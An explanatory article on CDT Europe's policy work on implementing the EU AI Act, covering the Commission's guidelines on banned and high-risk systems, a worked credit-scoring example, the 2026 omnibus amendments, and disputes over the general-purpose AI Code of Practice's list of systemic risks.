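# CDT Europe's work on how the EU AI Act is implemented and enforced

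## CDT Europe and the steps that put the AI Act into practice

The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT Europe) is a non-profit organisation in Brussels that works on human rights and democracy in European technology law. Much of its recent work concerns the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages that run until August 2028. In the meantime, the European Commission, the standards bodies and the national governments have to settle many questions that the legislators left open, and CDT Europe tries to influence their decisions.

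### The organisation

CDT Europe grew out of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group founded in 1994 and based in Washington. In a one-page profile, CDT Europe (2025) describes itself as part of "CDT Global", which has offices in Washington and Brussels. It is a separate legal entity. In *Europe Office*, CDT Europe describes itself as an international non-profit under Belgian law, with its own board and with audited accounts since 2020, its first full year of operation. It also states that it accepts no donations from private companies, but this statement does not cover the Washington organisation. For 2022 it named as funders the Open Society Foundations, Civitates, the European AI & Society Fund, the Omidyar Network and the Mozilla Foundation.

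One of those funders, the European AI & Society Fund, has since announced, in *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations*, a renewed grant of €120,000 to CDT Europe over two years. The money is for monitoring how the AI Act is put into practice, following up CDT Europe's research on remedies, and bringing other civil society groups into the process.

AI falls under Equity and Data, one of CDT Europe's three programmes. The programme aims to have developers and users of AI assess and document risks to human rights, and to secure explanations and remedies for people affected by automated decisions. Laura Lazaro Cabrera, CDT Europe's deputy director and counsel, directs the programme. Magdalena Maier has worked with her on the AI Act.

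### What the Act regulates

On 13 March 2024, the day the European Parliament approved the Act, CDT Europe published a guide to it. *A Series on the EU AI Act* (Lazaro Cabrera and McGowan, 2024) set out a structure that has changed little since.

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. Its strictest tier covers prohibited practices, which are listed in Article 5. The 2024 text had eight, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview now lists nine, because a 2026 amendment added systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. A company that breaks Article 5 risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

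High-risk AI systems are the tier below banned ones, and companies may sell and use them if they meet strict requirements. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, and product law requires an outside assessment. It can also be high-risk because it is used in one of the eight sensitive areas in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

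Most of the duties fall on the provider, who develops the system and puts it on the market. The provider must manage risks, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation and make human oversight possible. It must also complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the requirements. In most Annex III areas, the provider carries out this assessment itself. The deployer, who uses the system under its own authority, must monitor it and keep logs. Deployers that are public bodies, and some private ones, must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it. Breaches of these duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

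Article 50 sets a lighter tier of transparency duties. People should know when they are dealing with a chatbot, and providers must mark synthetic content so that software can detect it. Most other AI systems carry few obligations under the Act.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their systems. Providers must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable or far-reaching models. The Act presumes such a risk once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. The provider must then notify the Commission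 within two weeks, and can contest the presumption. If the classification stands, the provider must assess and reduce the risks, track serious incidents and keep the model secure. The maximum fine is again €15 million or 3% of turnover.

### Why a finished law was still open

A lawyer would have struggled to apply this text in 2024. Two of the bans depend on "significant harm" and a third on "detrimental or unfavourable treatment", and Lazaro Cabrera and McGowan pointed out that the Act defines neither term.

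The boundary of the high-risk tier is also open to interpretation. Under Article 6(3), a system in an Annex III area is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or a preparatory task for a human decision. The exception does not cover systems that profile people. Providers assess their own products and must document the assessment, but authorities see it only if they ask for it. A recruitment company that sells software for ranking applicants therefore has a commercial interest in a broad reading of "preparatory".

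The Act requires accuracy, robustness and good data but doesn't give the tests or thresholds an engineer would need to comply. It also requires providers of the largest models to assess systemic risks but sets no method for doing so. Each government chooses most of its own enforcers, and Lazaro Cabrera and McGowan expected expertise and approach to differ between countries as a result.

The AI Act follows the usual pattern of EU product law, which tends to set the aims in legislation and leave the technical detail to others. But more of the detail than usual concerns fundamental rights, and it is harder to write a technical specification for whether a welfare agency's scoring tool discriminates than for the breaking strain of a cable.

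### The four instruments

Commission guidelines explain how the Commission interprets a provision. The first two, published in February 2025, cover the prohibited practices and the definition of an AI system. Guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice has the final say on what EU law means. But because the Act is new and has no case law, regulators and companies' lawyers will probably start from the Commission's interpretation, so even a single example in a guideline is worth contesting.

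The Code of Practice for GPAI models was published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it, and companies, academics and civil society groups commented on the drafts. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, organised the process. Signing is voluntary. Providers that sign can use the Code to show that they meet their obligations, while those that refuse must show compliance with the same obligations by other means.

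Harmonised standards are technical specifications that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. JTC 21, a joint committee of two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, writes the standards for AI. Standards are voluntary, but once the EU has published a standard's reference in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it enjoys a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities must treat the matching legal requirements as met unless they can show otherwise. This legal effect is stronger than the Code's. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline by its research service, explicitly makes this distinction, although the Commission presents the Code as a tool comparable to standards. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for GPAI models.

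National authorities are the fourth instrument and the only one that can issue orders. Each member state needs at least one market surveillance authority, which investigates AI systems and can make a company correct, withdraw or recall them. Its decisions are binding, but the company can appeal them in court. A separate notifying authority approves the bodies that carry out third-party conformity assessments. Article 77 also lets fundamental rights authorities, such as equality bodies, obtain documents about high-risk systems.

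The Commission enforces the rules for GPAI models through the AI Office. The amending law of 2026 also extended the AI Office's sole supervision to many AI systems built on a GPAI model from the same corporate group, and to systems embedded in very large online platforms and search engines. Advocates concerned about a chatbot whose maker also trained the underlying model therefore usually need to persuade the AI Office in Brussels.

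### The dates, and how the AI omnibus moved them

The table gives the timetable as it stands after the amendments.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The eight original bans and the general provisions apply |
| 2 August 2025 | The rules for GPAI models, governance and penalties apply, without fines yet for GPAI providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules apply; the Commission can enforce the GPAI rules |
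| 2 December 2026 | The new ban on sexual and child abuse imagery applies; generative systems already on the market before August 2026 must mark their output |
| 2 August 2027 | Each member state should have at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing AI, in operation |
| 2 December 2027 | The rules for high-risk systems in Annex III apply |
| 2 August 2028 | The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply |

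The last two dates come from the AI omnibus, an amending law that the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025. Under the 2024 text, the Annex III rules would have applied from 2 August 2026 and the product rules from 2 August 2027, so the omnibus delays them by sixteen and twelve months respectively.

Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026. Pliauškaitė, in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, reported that negotiations with the Council, which represents the member states, ended without a deal on 28 April, in a session that many had hoped would be the last. The two sides reached a provisional deal on 7 May; Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026) attributes it to unfinished standards and guidance. Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June (European Parliament, 2026), and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported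 the Council's approval on 29 June. The text is dated 8 July. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the old Annex III deadline.

The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the change to the AI Act to delays in standards and in national arrangements for governance and conformity assessment, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. It then extended the deadline to August 2025, and they missed that too. The first harmonised standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

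The omnibus changed the Act's rules as well as its dates. The original Act required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI; now they need only take measures to support it. Providers that use the Article 6(3) exception must still register their systems in the EU database, but with less information. More kinds of companies may process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health data, to find and correct bias. Small and medium-sized firms, and some larger ones, get lighter procedures. CDT Europe opposed reopening the Act, for reasons best discussed alongside remedies.

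For the rules already in force, attention has moved to the Commission's capacity to enforce them. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when it gained the power to demand access to frontier models. The preamble to the omnibus asks the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent technical staff, but does not specify a number or a budget. In November 2026, the Commission requested more information from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, according to a press report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

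### How CDT Europe works

CDT Europe has no formal power over how the AI Act is put into practice and uses the ordinary methods of a small policy organisation, such as writing explainers. Its March 2024 guide needs some care today because several of its references follow the numbering of a draft. In the final Act, the exception from high-risk status is in Article 6(3) instead of 6(2a), the duty to document that exception is in Article 6(4) instead of 6(2b), deployers' duties are in Article 26 instead of 29, the basic duties of GPAI providers are in Article 53 instead of 52c, and the Advisory Forum is in Article 67 instead of 58a.

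CDT Europe also responds to official consultations. In an early submission on the Commission's proposal for the Act, which the guide cites, it criticised the risk categories for shifting between context, technology and human rights. In another consultation, open until 15 January 2027, the Commission is taking comments on a template for the fundamental rights impact assessment, which certain deployers must complete under Article 27 from December 2027.

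Joint letters give up detail to gain more signatories. On 13 November 2025, six days before the Commission proposed the omnibus, CDT Europe (2025) announced that it had joined 126 organisations in a letter against weakening the EU's digital laws. The letter is good evidence of CDT Europe's position but not of its particular influence, since many other organisations signed.

CDT Europe's monthly AI Bulletin mainly reports news. The May 2026 issue covered the omnibus deal and new draft guidance on high-risk systems and transparency (CDT Europe, 2026). The June issue reported progress on oversight bodies and guidance after "various months of delays" (Duprat-Macabies, 2026). For smaller groups that cannot afford staff in Brussels, such a digest may be the main way to learn that a consultation has opened. CDT Europe also presents its arguments at conferences, for example in a session on remedies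 under the Act at MozFest, the Mozilla Foundation's festival.

On 16 November 2026, the AI Act's Advisory Forum elected CDT Europe's Lazaro Cabrera as one of its two co-chairs for the next two years. The forum, made up of companies, academics and civil society groups, advises the Commission and the member states' AI Board. It had first met in June, and the election took place at its second meeting. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, she represents the forum's non-commercial members, and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese analytics company Starkdata represents the commercial ones. The post brings CDT Europe more access than power, since the forum can prepare advice only when the Commission or the Board requests it, as Lazaro Cabrera and McGowan observed in 2024. At the November meeting, the AI Office proposed the possible subjects,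 including AI companions and AI agents.

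## Guidelines on what counts as AI, what is banned and what is high-risk

A company's duties under the AI Act depend on whether its product is an AI system, whether Article 5 bans it and, if not, whether it is high-risk. The Commission issued guidelines on the first two questions in February 2025 and draft guidelines on the third in May 2026. CDT Europe's most detailed criticism is of the draft.

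### The 2024 consultation

The Commission held a single consultation on the definition of an AI system and the prohibited practices from 13 November to 11 December 2024. The questionnaire, reproduced in the reply by the digital rights group Access Now, had one section on each subject and was available only in English. Respondents could skip questions or answer as a group, and the Commission encouraged them to describe concrete cases.

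The Commission received nearly 400 replies, 47.2% from industry and 5.74% from individual citizens. The imbalance is unsurprising, since respondents had four weeks to answer a questionnaire in legal English, which favours organisations that employ lawyers. The shares don't show whose arguments the Commission accepted, because one well-documented case can count for more than many general complaints.

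On 16 January 2025, after the deadline, 21 digital rights organisations published a joint statement on the coming guidelines. CDT Europe was not listed among the signatories. According to Agence Europe's *NGOs call on European Commission to prioritise fundamental rights*, the organisations wanted the Commission to make clear that the ban on social scoring covers practices already in use in Europe, especially in welfare and migration procedures.

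### What the Commission decided in February 2025

The bans began to apply on 2 February 2025, before the Commission had issued guidance on them. It published the guidelines on prohibited practices on 4 February and those on the definition of an AI system on 6 February, according to Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines*.

CDT Europe set out its view of the bans in a guide of March 2024, before the consultation and the guidelines. In it, Lazaro Cabrera and McGowan distinguished bans that depend on a system's effect from bans that depend on its function. An inspector applying a function-based ban mainly has to establish what the system does. An effect-based ban also requires proof of harm or unfavourable treatment, which a company can dispute, so the Commission's examples matter more for effect-based bans.

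The ban on emotion recognition at work and in education is based on what a system does. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* reported that under the guidelines, employers cannot use webcams or voice recognition to track their employees' emotions. eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* describes the exceptions, for safety and medical purposes, as narrow. The Act defines emotion recognition as working from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so the ban doesn't cover software that judges an employee's mood from the wording of emails. Outside workplaces and schools, emotion recognition is high-risk, not banned. A shop could use it on customers if the system met the Act's high-risk requirements and the shop complied with data protection law.

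Article 5 bans social scoring, which it defines as scoring people on their behaviour or personal characteristics, when the score leads to detrimental treatment that is disproportionate or occurs in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. The Commission counts profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person from personal data, as a form of evaluation under this ban. Covington's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) cites the guidelines' example of a banned practice, in which an insurer uses people's spending and other financial information to decide whether they can have life insurance. Lawful credit scoring is still allowed.

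In both cases, a company predicts something about a customer from financial records, and the main difference is how relevant the records are to the decision. The same reasoning applies to public bodies. BusinessWorld reported that the ban covers welfare agencies that score people on unrelated data such as origin and race, which gives the 21 organisations part of what they asked for. An agency that scores claimants only on income and household data could still argue that its data are relevant, and would then have to meet the high-risk requirements instead.

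The guidelines on the definition received less press attention but may exclude more systems. Article 3 of the Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The preamble excludes traditional software and systems that only execute rules written by people. The Commission's guidelines went further and excluded some simple statistical methods. They named linear and logistic regression, two standard ways of fitting a formula to past data, on the grounds that such models can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing". The passage concerns systems that speed up or approximate established methods of mathematical optimisation. It is unclear whether it also covers a regression that scores people, a question CDT Europe took up in 2026.

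The February 2025 guidelines predate the ninth ban, which is now in force and covers child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The European Commission gives the example of "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into nude images. For images of adults, the ban depends on consent, which no provider can determine from the image, even though the ban looks function-based. Companies will want to know what precautions the Commission expects for a general image generator.

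### The draft on high-risk systems

The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on high-risk classification. The Commission published a draft on 19 May. The part on Annex III alone runs to nearly 150 pages and goes through the listed uses one by one, with examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not.

In its response, CDT Europe asks for Annex III to be read neither too broadly nor too narrowly, according to *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*, a summary by CADE, a project that supports civil society groups in digital policy. Most of CDT Europe's specific requests would expand the high-risk category.

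The first concerns the exception in Article 6(3), which the Commission calls the filter. Its four conditions cover systems that perform a narrow procedural task, do preparatory work, improve the result of something a person has already done, or detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human review. But the article opens with a more general test, which exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The Act is unclear about what happens when a system meets one of the four conditions and still influences the outcome.

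CDT Europe wants the guidelines to state that a system that materially influences decisions stays high-risk even where it appears to meet one of the conditions for exemption. For example, a benefits office might buy software that sorts new claims into "complete" and "needs checking". The provider can call this preparatory work, since an official decides every claim. But if claims marked "needs checking" wait three months longer and officials refuse them more often, the sorting has affected the result.

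The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) let a provider use the filter if it can show that at least one condition holds and that the system does no profiling. When several AI components work together, however, the Commission assesses them as a whole. A component cannot use the filter if the combined system influences key aspects of a decision, and the same rule applies to AI agents that act in linked steps. Preparatory functions can still qualify if they are genuinely separable and do not feed into outputs that materially influence an individual case. CDT Europe is in effect asking the Commission to apply this stricter test to every system.

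The provider makes the first judgement alone, and without a test of material influence, its self-assessment could be accurate and still leave out the most important fact about the system, which is how much it influences decisions. A provider could object that legislators wrote the four conditions to give companies something definite to check, and that "material influence" has no threshold. The objection has some force because the article states that the exception applies where any of the conditions holds, but "preparatory" is hardly more definite than "material".

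### Human oversight

CDT Europe and the Commission agree on the rule for human oversight but not on the examples. The Commission writes in the draft that human involvement has no effect on whether a system falls under Annex III, because it does not change the system's purpose. Human involvement can matter only under the filter, as evidence that a task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement on finished human work. A provider therefore cannot avoid the high-risk category just by requiring a human to approve the output.

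According to CADE, CDT Europe objects that several examples in the draft wrongly suggest the opposite. It wants more emphasis on automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output even when they are formally responsible for the decision. A recruiter who receives 400 applications in ranked order may be free to read them all, but is unlikely to notice the applicant ranked 390th.

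The wording of the examples matters because many compliance officers will look for the one closest to their own product and stop reading there. If that example describes a system as low-risk and mentions a human reviewer in the same sentence, they will conclude that human review makes a system low-risk, regardless of the general rule a hundred pages earlier.

### A loan application and a logistic regression

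CDT Europe also opposes suggestions to exclude systems built on linear or logistic regression from Annex III. It argues that these systems can significantly affect fundamental rights in credit scoring, insurance pricing and welfare decisions.

A bank wants to estimate the probability that an applicant will fail to repay a loan. It fits a logistic regression to its past loans: an algorithm chooses the weights that best match who repaid and who did not. The result is a short formula:

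z = −2.0 + 3.0 × (share of income that goes to debts) − 0.1 × (years in current job) + 0.7 × (1 if the applicant lives in district B, otherwise 0)

The model then converts z into a probability with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The bank refuses anyone whose probability of default is above 30%. Two applicants each spend 40% of their income on debts and have been in their job for three years, but they live in different districts.

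| | Applicant in district A | Applicant in district B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Debts (3.0 × 0.40) | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Job (−0.1 × 3) | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| District | 0 | +0.7 |
| z | −1.1 | −0.4 |
| Probability of default | 25% | 40% |
| Decision | Loan | Refusal |

In the model, the address alone roughly doubles the odds of default (e^0.7 ≈ 2), and this changes the decision. If most residents of district B belong to one minority, the model treats that minority worse, even though the bank never asked about ethnicity. The weight may itself result from earlier discrimination. If lenders used to charge people in district B higher interest, more of them will have defaulted, and the algorithm will have learned from those defaults.

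If this formula counts as a high-risk system, the provider must check the training data for bias, among other duties, and the bank must assess the effects on fundamental rights. The filter cannot exempt the formula, because scoring an individual's credit is profiling. These duties apply only if a regression meets the definition of an AI system. If it does not, a provider that now sells a more complex model could avoid them by switching to a regression that leads the bank to refuse many of the same people.

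There is a reasonable case for leaving such models out. Banks have used them for decades, and anyone with a spreadsheet can fit one. If every fitted formula counts as AI, companies must check a lot of ordinary software against the Act, which the preamble was meant to spare them. A regression is also easy to inspect. The 0.7 for district B is visible in the formula, whereas an auditor might need weeks to find the same effect in a large neural network. Banks also already have supervisors, and DLA Piper (2026) points out that the sector's existing rules on such models are stringent and that applying the AI Act on top of them is a key challenge.

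CDT Europe has the stronger argument on Annex III. The annex covers only certain uses, so a regression that forecasts ice cream sales is free of high-risk duties even if it counts as AI. A readable weight protects the applicant in district B only if someone has to read it. The Act's wording also provides a workable boundary. A points table that a credit officer wrote by hand follows human rules, while a regression derives its weights from data. The objection about existing supervision is better, but it supports coordinating the two sets of rules for banks and has little relevance to welfare agencies, which have no banking supervisor.

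The Commission's draft treats "creditworthiness" and "credit score" as separate uses, both high-risk when the system evaluates a natural person. Sole traders count as natural persons, yet in one example the Commission excludes from the high-risk category a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business on business data alone. It also excludes the assessment of an owner who personally backs a company loan, though in both cases a bad score can cost an individual money.

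### Schools, tax credits, biometrics and migration

The list in Annex III is exhaustive, and the Commission can change it only through a separate legal act. CDT Europe therefore has to argue that the existing entries, properly read, cover the systems it worries about.

CDT Europe's argument on schools is probably its easiest to defend. Summative assessment grades what a pupil has learned, as in a final exam. Formative assessment takes place during the course and helps decide what the pupil does next. CDT Europe argues that AI used for formative assessment can significantly influence learning outcomes and should be high-risk too. The education entry in Annex III supports this, since it covers the evaluation of learning outcomes "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process". A maths program that keeps giving a twelve-year-old easier exercises can put her a year behind,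 even if it never grades her. But a broad reading could cover every vocabulary app with an adaptive quiz, and a school might drop a useful tool to avoid the paperwork. The Commission could address that concern by excluding low-stakes practice but not formative assessment in general.

Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for "essential public assistance benefits and services", or to reduce or reclaim them. CDT Europe wants the administration of tax credits to be covered too where it affects access to social support. For a low-income family, it makes little difference whether support arrives as a benefit payment or through the tax office. In the Netherlands, the tax administration pays childcare benefit, and it wrongly pursued thousands of families for fraud after using a risk-scoring model to select claims for checks. Many tax credits, such as those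 for corporate research, have nothing to do with social assistance, but CDT Europe's condition seems to exclude them.

CDT Europe asks for a wider reading in two more areas, biometric categorisation and migration management. Biometric categorisation means sorting people by characteristics that software infers from their bodies. Article 5 bans it for certain inferences, including race, religion and political opinions, while Annex III covers sensitive or protected characteristics more generally. A narrow reading of the annex would therefore leave some of these systems neither banned nor subject to the high-risk requirements. In migration, the annex covers polygraphs, risk assessments of people who want to enter, tools that help examine asylum and visa applications, and systems that identify people at borders. Exclusions matter here because asylum seekers are poorly placed to discover that software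 played a part in a refusal.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

Classification depends on the purpose that the provider gives a system. The Commission writes in the draft that a system cannot be high-risk under Annex III if that purpose includes none of the uses listed there. This works well for a program that does one thing, but less well for a general-purpose chatbot, which an office manager can ask to rank job applicants even if its maker never intended that use.

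Under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. CDT Europe wants the Commission to specify when this happens. The office manager might trigger the rule by typing a single request, or only by building a regular hiring procedure around the chatbot. If one request is enough, a firm with ten employees could owe technical documentation for a model it cannot inspect, but if the threshold is high, applicants may face an automated ranking for which nobody has taken on a provider's duties. Guidelines could at least stop providers from advertising a tool to personnel departments while disclaiming hiring in its terms of use.

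Business groups, by contrast, complain that the draft leaves legal uncertainty and could classify too many systems as high-risk, including general-purpose AI, as Borak (2026) reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*. The law firm Osborne Clarke likewise warned clients in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the filter could be narrower than many providers expect. Both sides want a clearer line for general-purpose systems but disagree on where to draw it.

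The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published a final version as of early December, so it is too early to tell which of CDT Europe's requests it will accept. The delay of the Annex III rules to December 2027 gives the Commission time to revise the examples, but providers are already designing the products they will sell under those rules.

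## The code of practice for general-purpose models and the technical standards

A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so the dispute over its risks was about the Code of Practice instead of the guidelines. CDT Europe took part in drafting the Code, and in the spring of 2025 it campaigned over the Code's list of risks that providers of the most capable models must assess.

### Drafting the Code

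Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, starting in September 2024. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), more than 1,000 participants contributed. Lazaro Cabrera was one of them. Participants could comment on the drafts, but the experts decided what went into the text. The three drafts came out in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version on 10 July 2025, about two months late, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025).

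The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to models with systemic risk. Under it, a signatory must identify the systemic risks of its model, analyse each one, decide what level of risk it will accept and take measures to stay below that level. Providers don't have to analyse or limit a risk that is excluded at the first step, so much of the argument was about which risks to list.

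In the first draft, the list began with cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and ended with "large-scale illegal discrimination". In its comments, CDT Europe (2024) asked the experts to remove both adjectives. It argued that "large-scale" could lead providers to neglect discrimination against small minorities, and that "illegal" would leave out grounds such as socio-economic status, which EU equality law does not protect. It also wanted the list to include invasions of privacy, mass surveillance, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

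CDT Europe thought the experts had ranked the risks in the wrong order. It saw no clear evidence that current or imminent models added much to the existing danger of cyberattacks or biological weapons, whereas researchers had repeatedly documented bias. Its concern about bias was well founded, but its case for ranking bias above the other risks was weaker. Developers test whether a model helps people build biological weapons to find out before an attack, so the absence of past harm is a poor reason to put that test last. Models have also become much better at hacking since 2024, so AI-assisted cyberattacks are no longer a speculative risk.

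Some of CDT Europe's requests would have made the Code less restrictive. It wanted an explicit reference to freedom of expression, because overly broad measures against weapons or sexual content could also hamper vaccine research or sex education. It also asked the experts to clarify that open-source developers do not need an acceptable use policy, since most open-source licences do not restrict what people do with the software.

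### The two lists in the third draft

In March 2025 the experts made only four risks compulsory: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They moved discrimination to a second list, which also contained privacy, freedom of expression, sexual abuse imagery, the environment and democratic processes. A second list had existed since the first draft, but *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) pointed out that the risks on it had gone from "additional" to "optional". For each of the four compulsory risks, a provider had to define tiers of severity, including one it would treat as unacceptable. It had to take up a risk from the second list only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities".

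The experts had good reasons for this. Article 3 of the Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", and high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Read literally, this definition excludes harms that almost any chatbot can cause, however serious. Sexist text is one such harm, since small and outdated models produce it too.

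They also wrote that other rules were better suited to the remaining risks, and named the Act's own provisions on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. This division makes sense for discrimination, because much depends on how a customer uses the model, and the developer may not know, for example, that a bank is using it to assess loan applications.

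The experts also wanted to make compliance easy for companies that already had safety frameworks, according to *Civil society's urgent warning*, a joint letter that CDT Europe signed. A voluntary code achieves little if the main developers refuse to sign it. Tiers suit some risks better than others. A developer can describe the point at which a model gives a novice real help with a nerve agent, and can withhold the model at that point. It is much harder to say how much bias should stop a release, because every model has some.

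### CDT Europe's reading of systemic risk

*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark*, CDT Europe's reply of 18 March 2025, starts from another part of the same definition, which expressly includes negative effects on fundamental rights. Recital 110, in the Act's preamble, lists harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy as examples of systemic risks.

A model first has to qualify as one with systemic risk, usually because of the amount of computation used to train it. Under the draft, its provider would then assess whether each optional risk arose from the capabilities that distinguish the most advanced models. CDT Europe objected to this second test, arguing that systemic risk grows with a model's reach as well as its capabilities, so a model that thousands of companies build on can spread an old bias much further than before.

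CDT Europe also argued that discrimination would meet the experts' own test. It cited research on African American English, which found that larger models understood the dialect better but could be more prejudiced against it. This finding counters the claim that bias is unrelated to advanced capabilities, but it concerns one dialect and cannot establish the same for every kind of discrimination.

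The experts have the better case on the wording of the definition, because the phrase about high-impact capabilities would add very little if reach alone were enough. But recital 110 is a strong argument against making it optional to examine discrimination, because legislators are unlikely to have chosen examples that their own definition excludes. Together, the two passages support a duty to examine the risk of discrimination for each model and to treat it as systemic where it meets the definition.

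### The gaps in the other laws

CDT Europe then went through the laws the experts relied on. Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to AI systems, but a system built on a powerful model may fall outside them. For example, a company might offer a chatbot that advises people on what salary to ask for, and the underlying model might suggest lower figures to women. The chatbot does not select or evaluate workers for an employer, so it is probably not high-risk, and the company would then have no duty under the Act to look for the bias.

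CDT Europe found the protection incomplete even for high-risk systems. Only public bodies and some private deployers must assess effects on fundamental rights. Providers must manage risks, but Article 9 limits this duty to risks they can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information. CDT Europe concluded that the duty would not cover risks stemming from the model. That goes a little too far, since a provider can filter the model's answers or switch to another model. However, the provider needs information to choose a less biased model. The draft required model developers to document how they looked for bias in their data, but not to share this with the companies building on their models.

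The gaps in the two platform laws are clearer. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments that cover fundamental rights, but only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. This excludes a developer that sells access to a model but runs no such service. The Digital Markets Act applies to companies that the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers", and it does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights.

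CDT Europe's case is weakest on the GDPR, which applies to any developer that processes personal data within its scope, whatever the size of the model. Its main complaint was uncertainty. In a 2024 opinion, the EU's data protection authorities said that whether a model is anonymous, and therefore outside the GDPR, must be assessed case by case. They also described possible safeguards but did not prescribe any. CDT Europe wanted the Code to make these safeguards common practice. That would have helped regulators, but CDT Europe was asking for clearer rules in an area that already has some.

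CDT Europe also noted that the optional list weakened parts of the draft it liked. The experts had strengthened the requirement for independent outside assessments, but assessors only had to examine the risks the provider had identified. If a company left out discrimination, no one had to question the omission. Publication had also become the exception, with providers publishing their safety documents only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

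### The letter and the op-ed

In late March, CDT Europe joined 15 other organisations and individuals in the letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. In response to the point about existing safety frameworks, the signatories wrote that all but one of the company frameworks the experts had cited failed to meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse material. Building the Code around these frameworks would therefore have left the same gap in the Code.

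The signatories also relied on a letter of 25 March in which politicians who had negotiated the Act for the Parliament and the Council rejected the narrow reading of systemic risk. The letter mattered politically, but it is weaker as legal evidence because the EU's courts interpret the text that legislators adopted and give little weight to what some of them write afterwards.

Lazaro Cabrera's op-ed appeared on 28 March. One of her co-authors, Laura Caroli, had worked on the Act as a Parliament adviser. The op-ed used the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to show what the optional list could mean in practice. Based on its maker's statements, R1 fell below the Act's computing threshold, but the Commission could still designate it as a systemic-risk model, for instance because of its number of users. DeepSeek could then have signed the Code without addressing the harmful bias that outside testers had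 reported. The example is well chosen because a model designated for its reach would have been subject to a list based on capabilities.

They also traced recital 110 to the Hiroshima code of conduct, an international text under which developers of advanced AI should pay attention to bias and privacy. The Act requires codes of practice to take such international approaches into account.

### What changed in the final Code

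The experts kept the four compulsory risks but no longer treated the rest as optional. Under the final Code, a provider must also follow a structured process to identify other systemic risks, and consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. If it finds one, it must analyse the risk and decide whether it is acceptable, as it does for the four.

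| Risk | First draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, manipulation | On the main list | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Discrimination | On the main list if large-scale and illegal | Optional | Provider must consider it |
| Privacy | Not on the main list | Optional | Provider must consider it |
| Sexual abuse imagery | Not on the main list | Optional | Provider must consider it |

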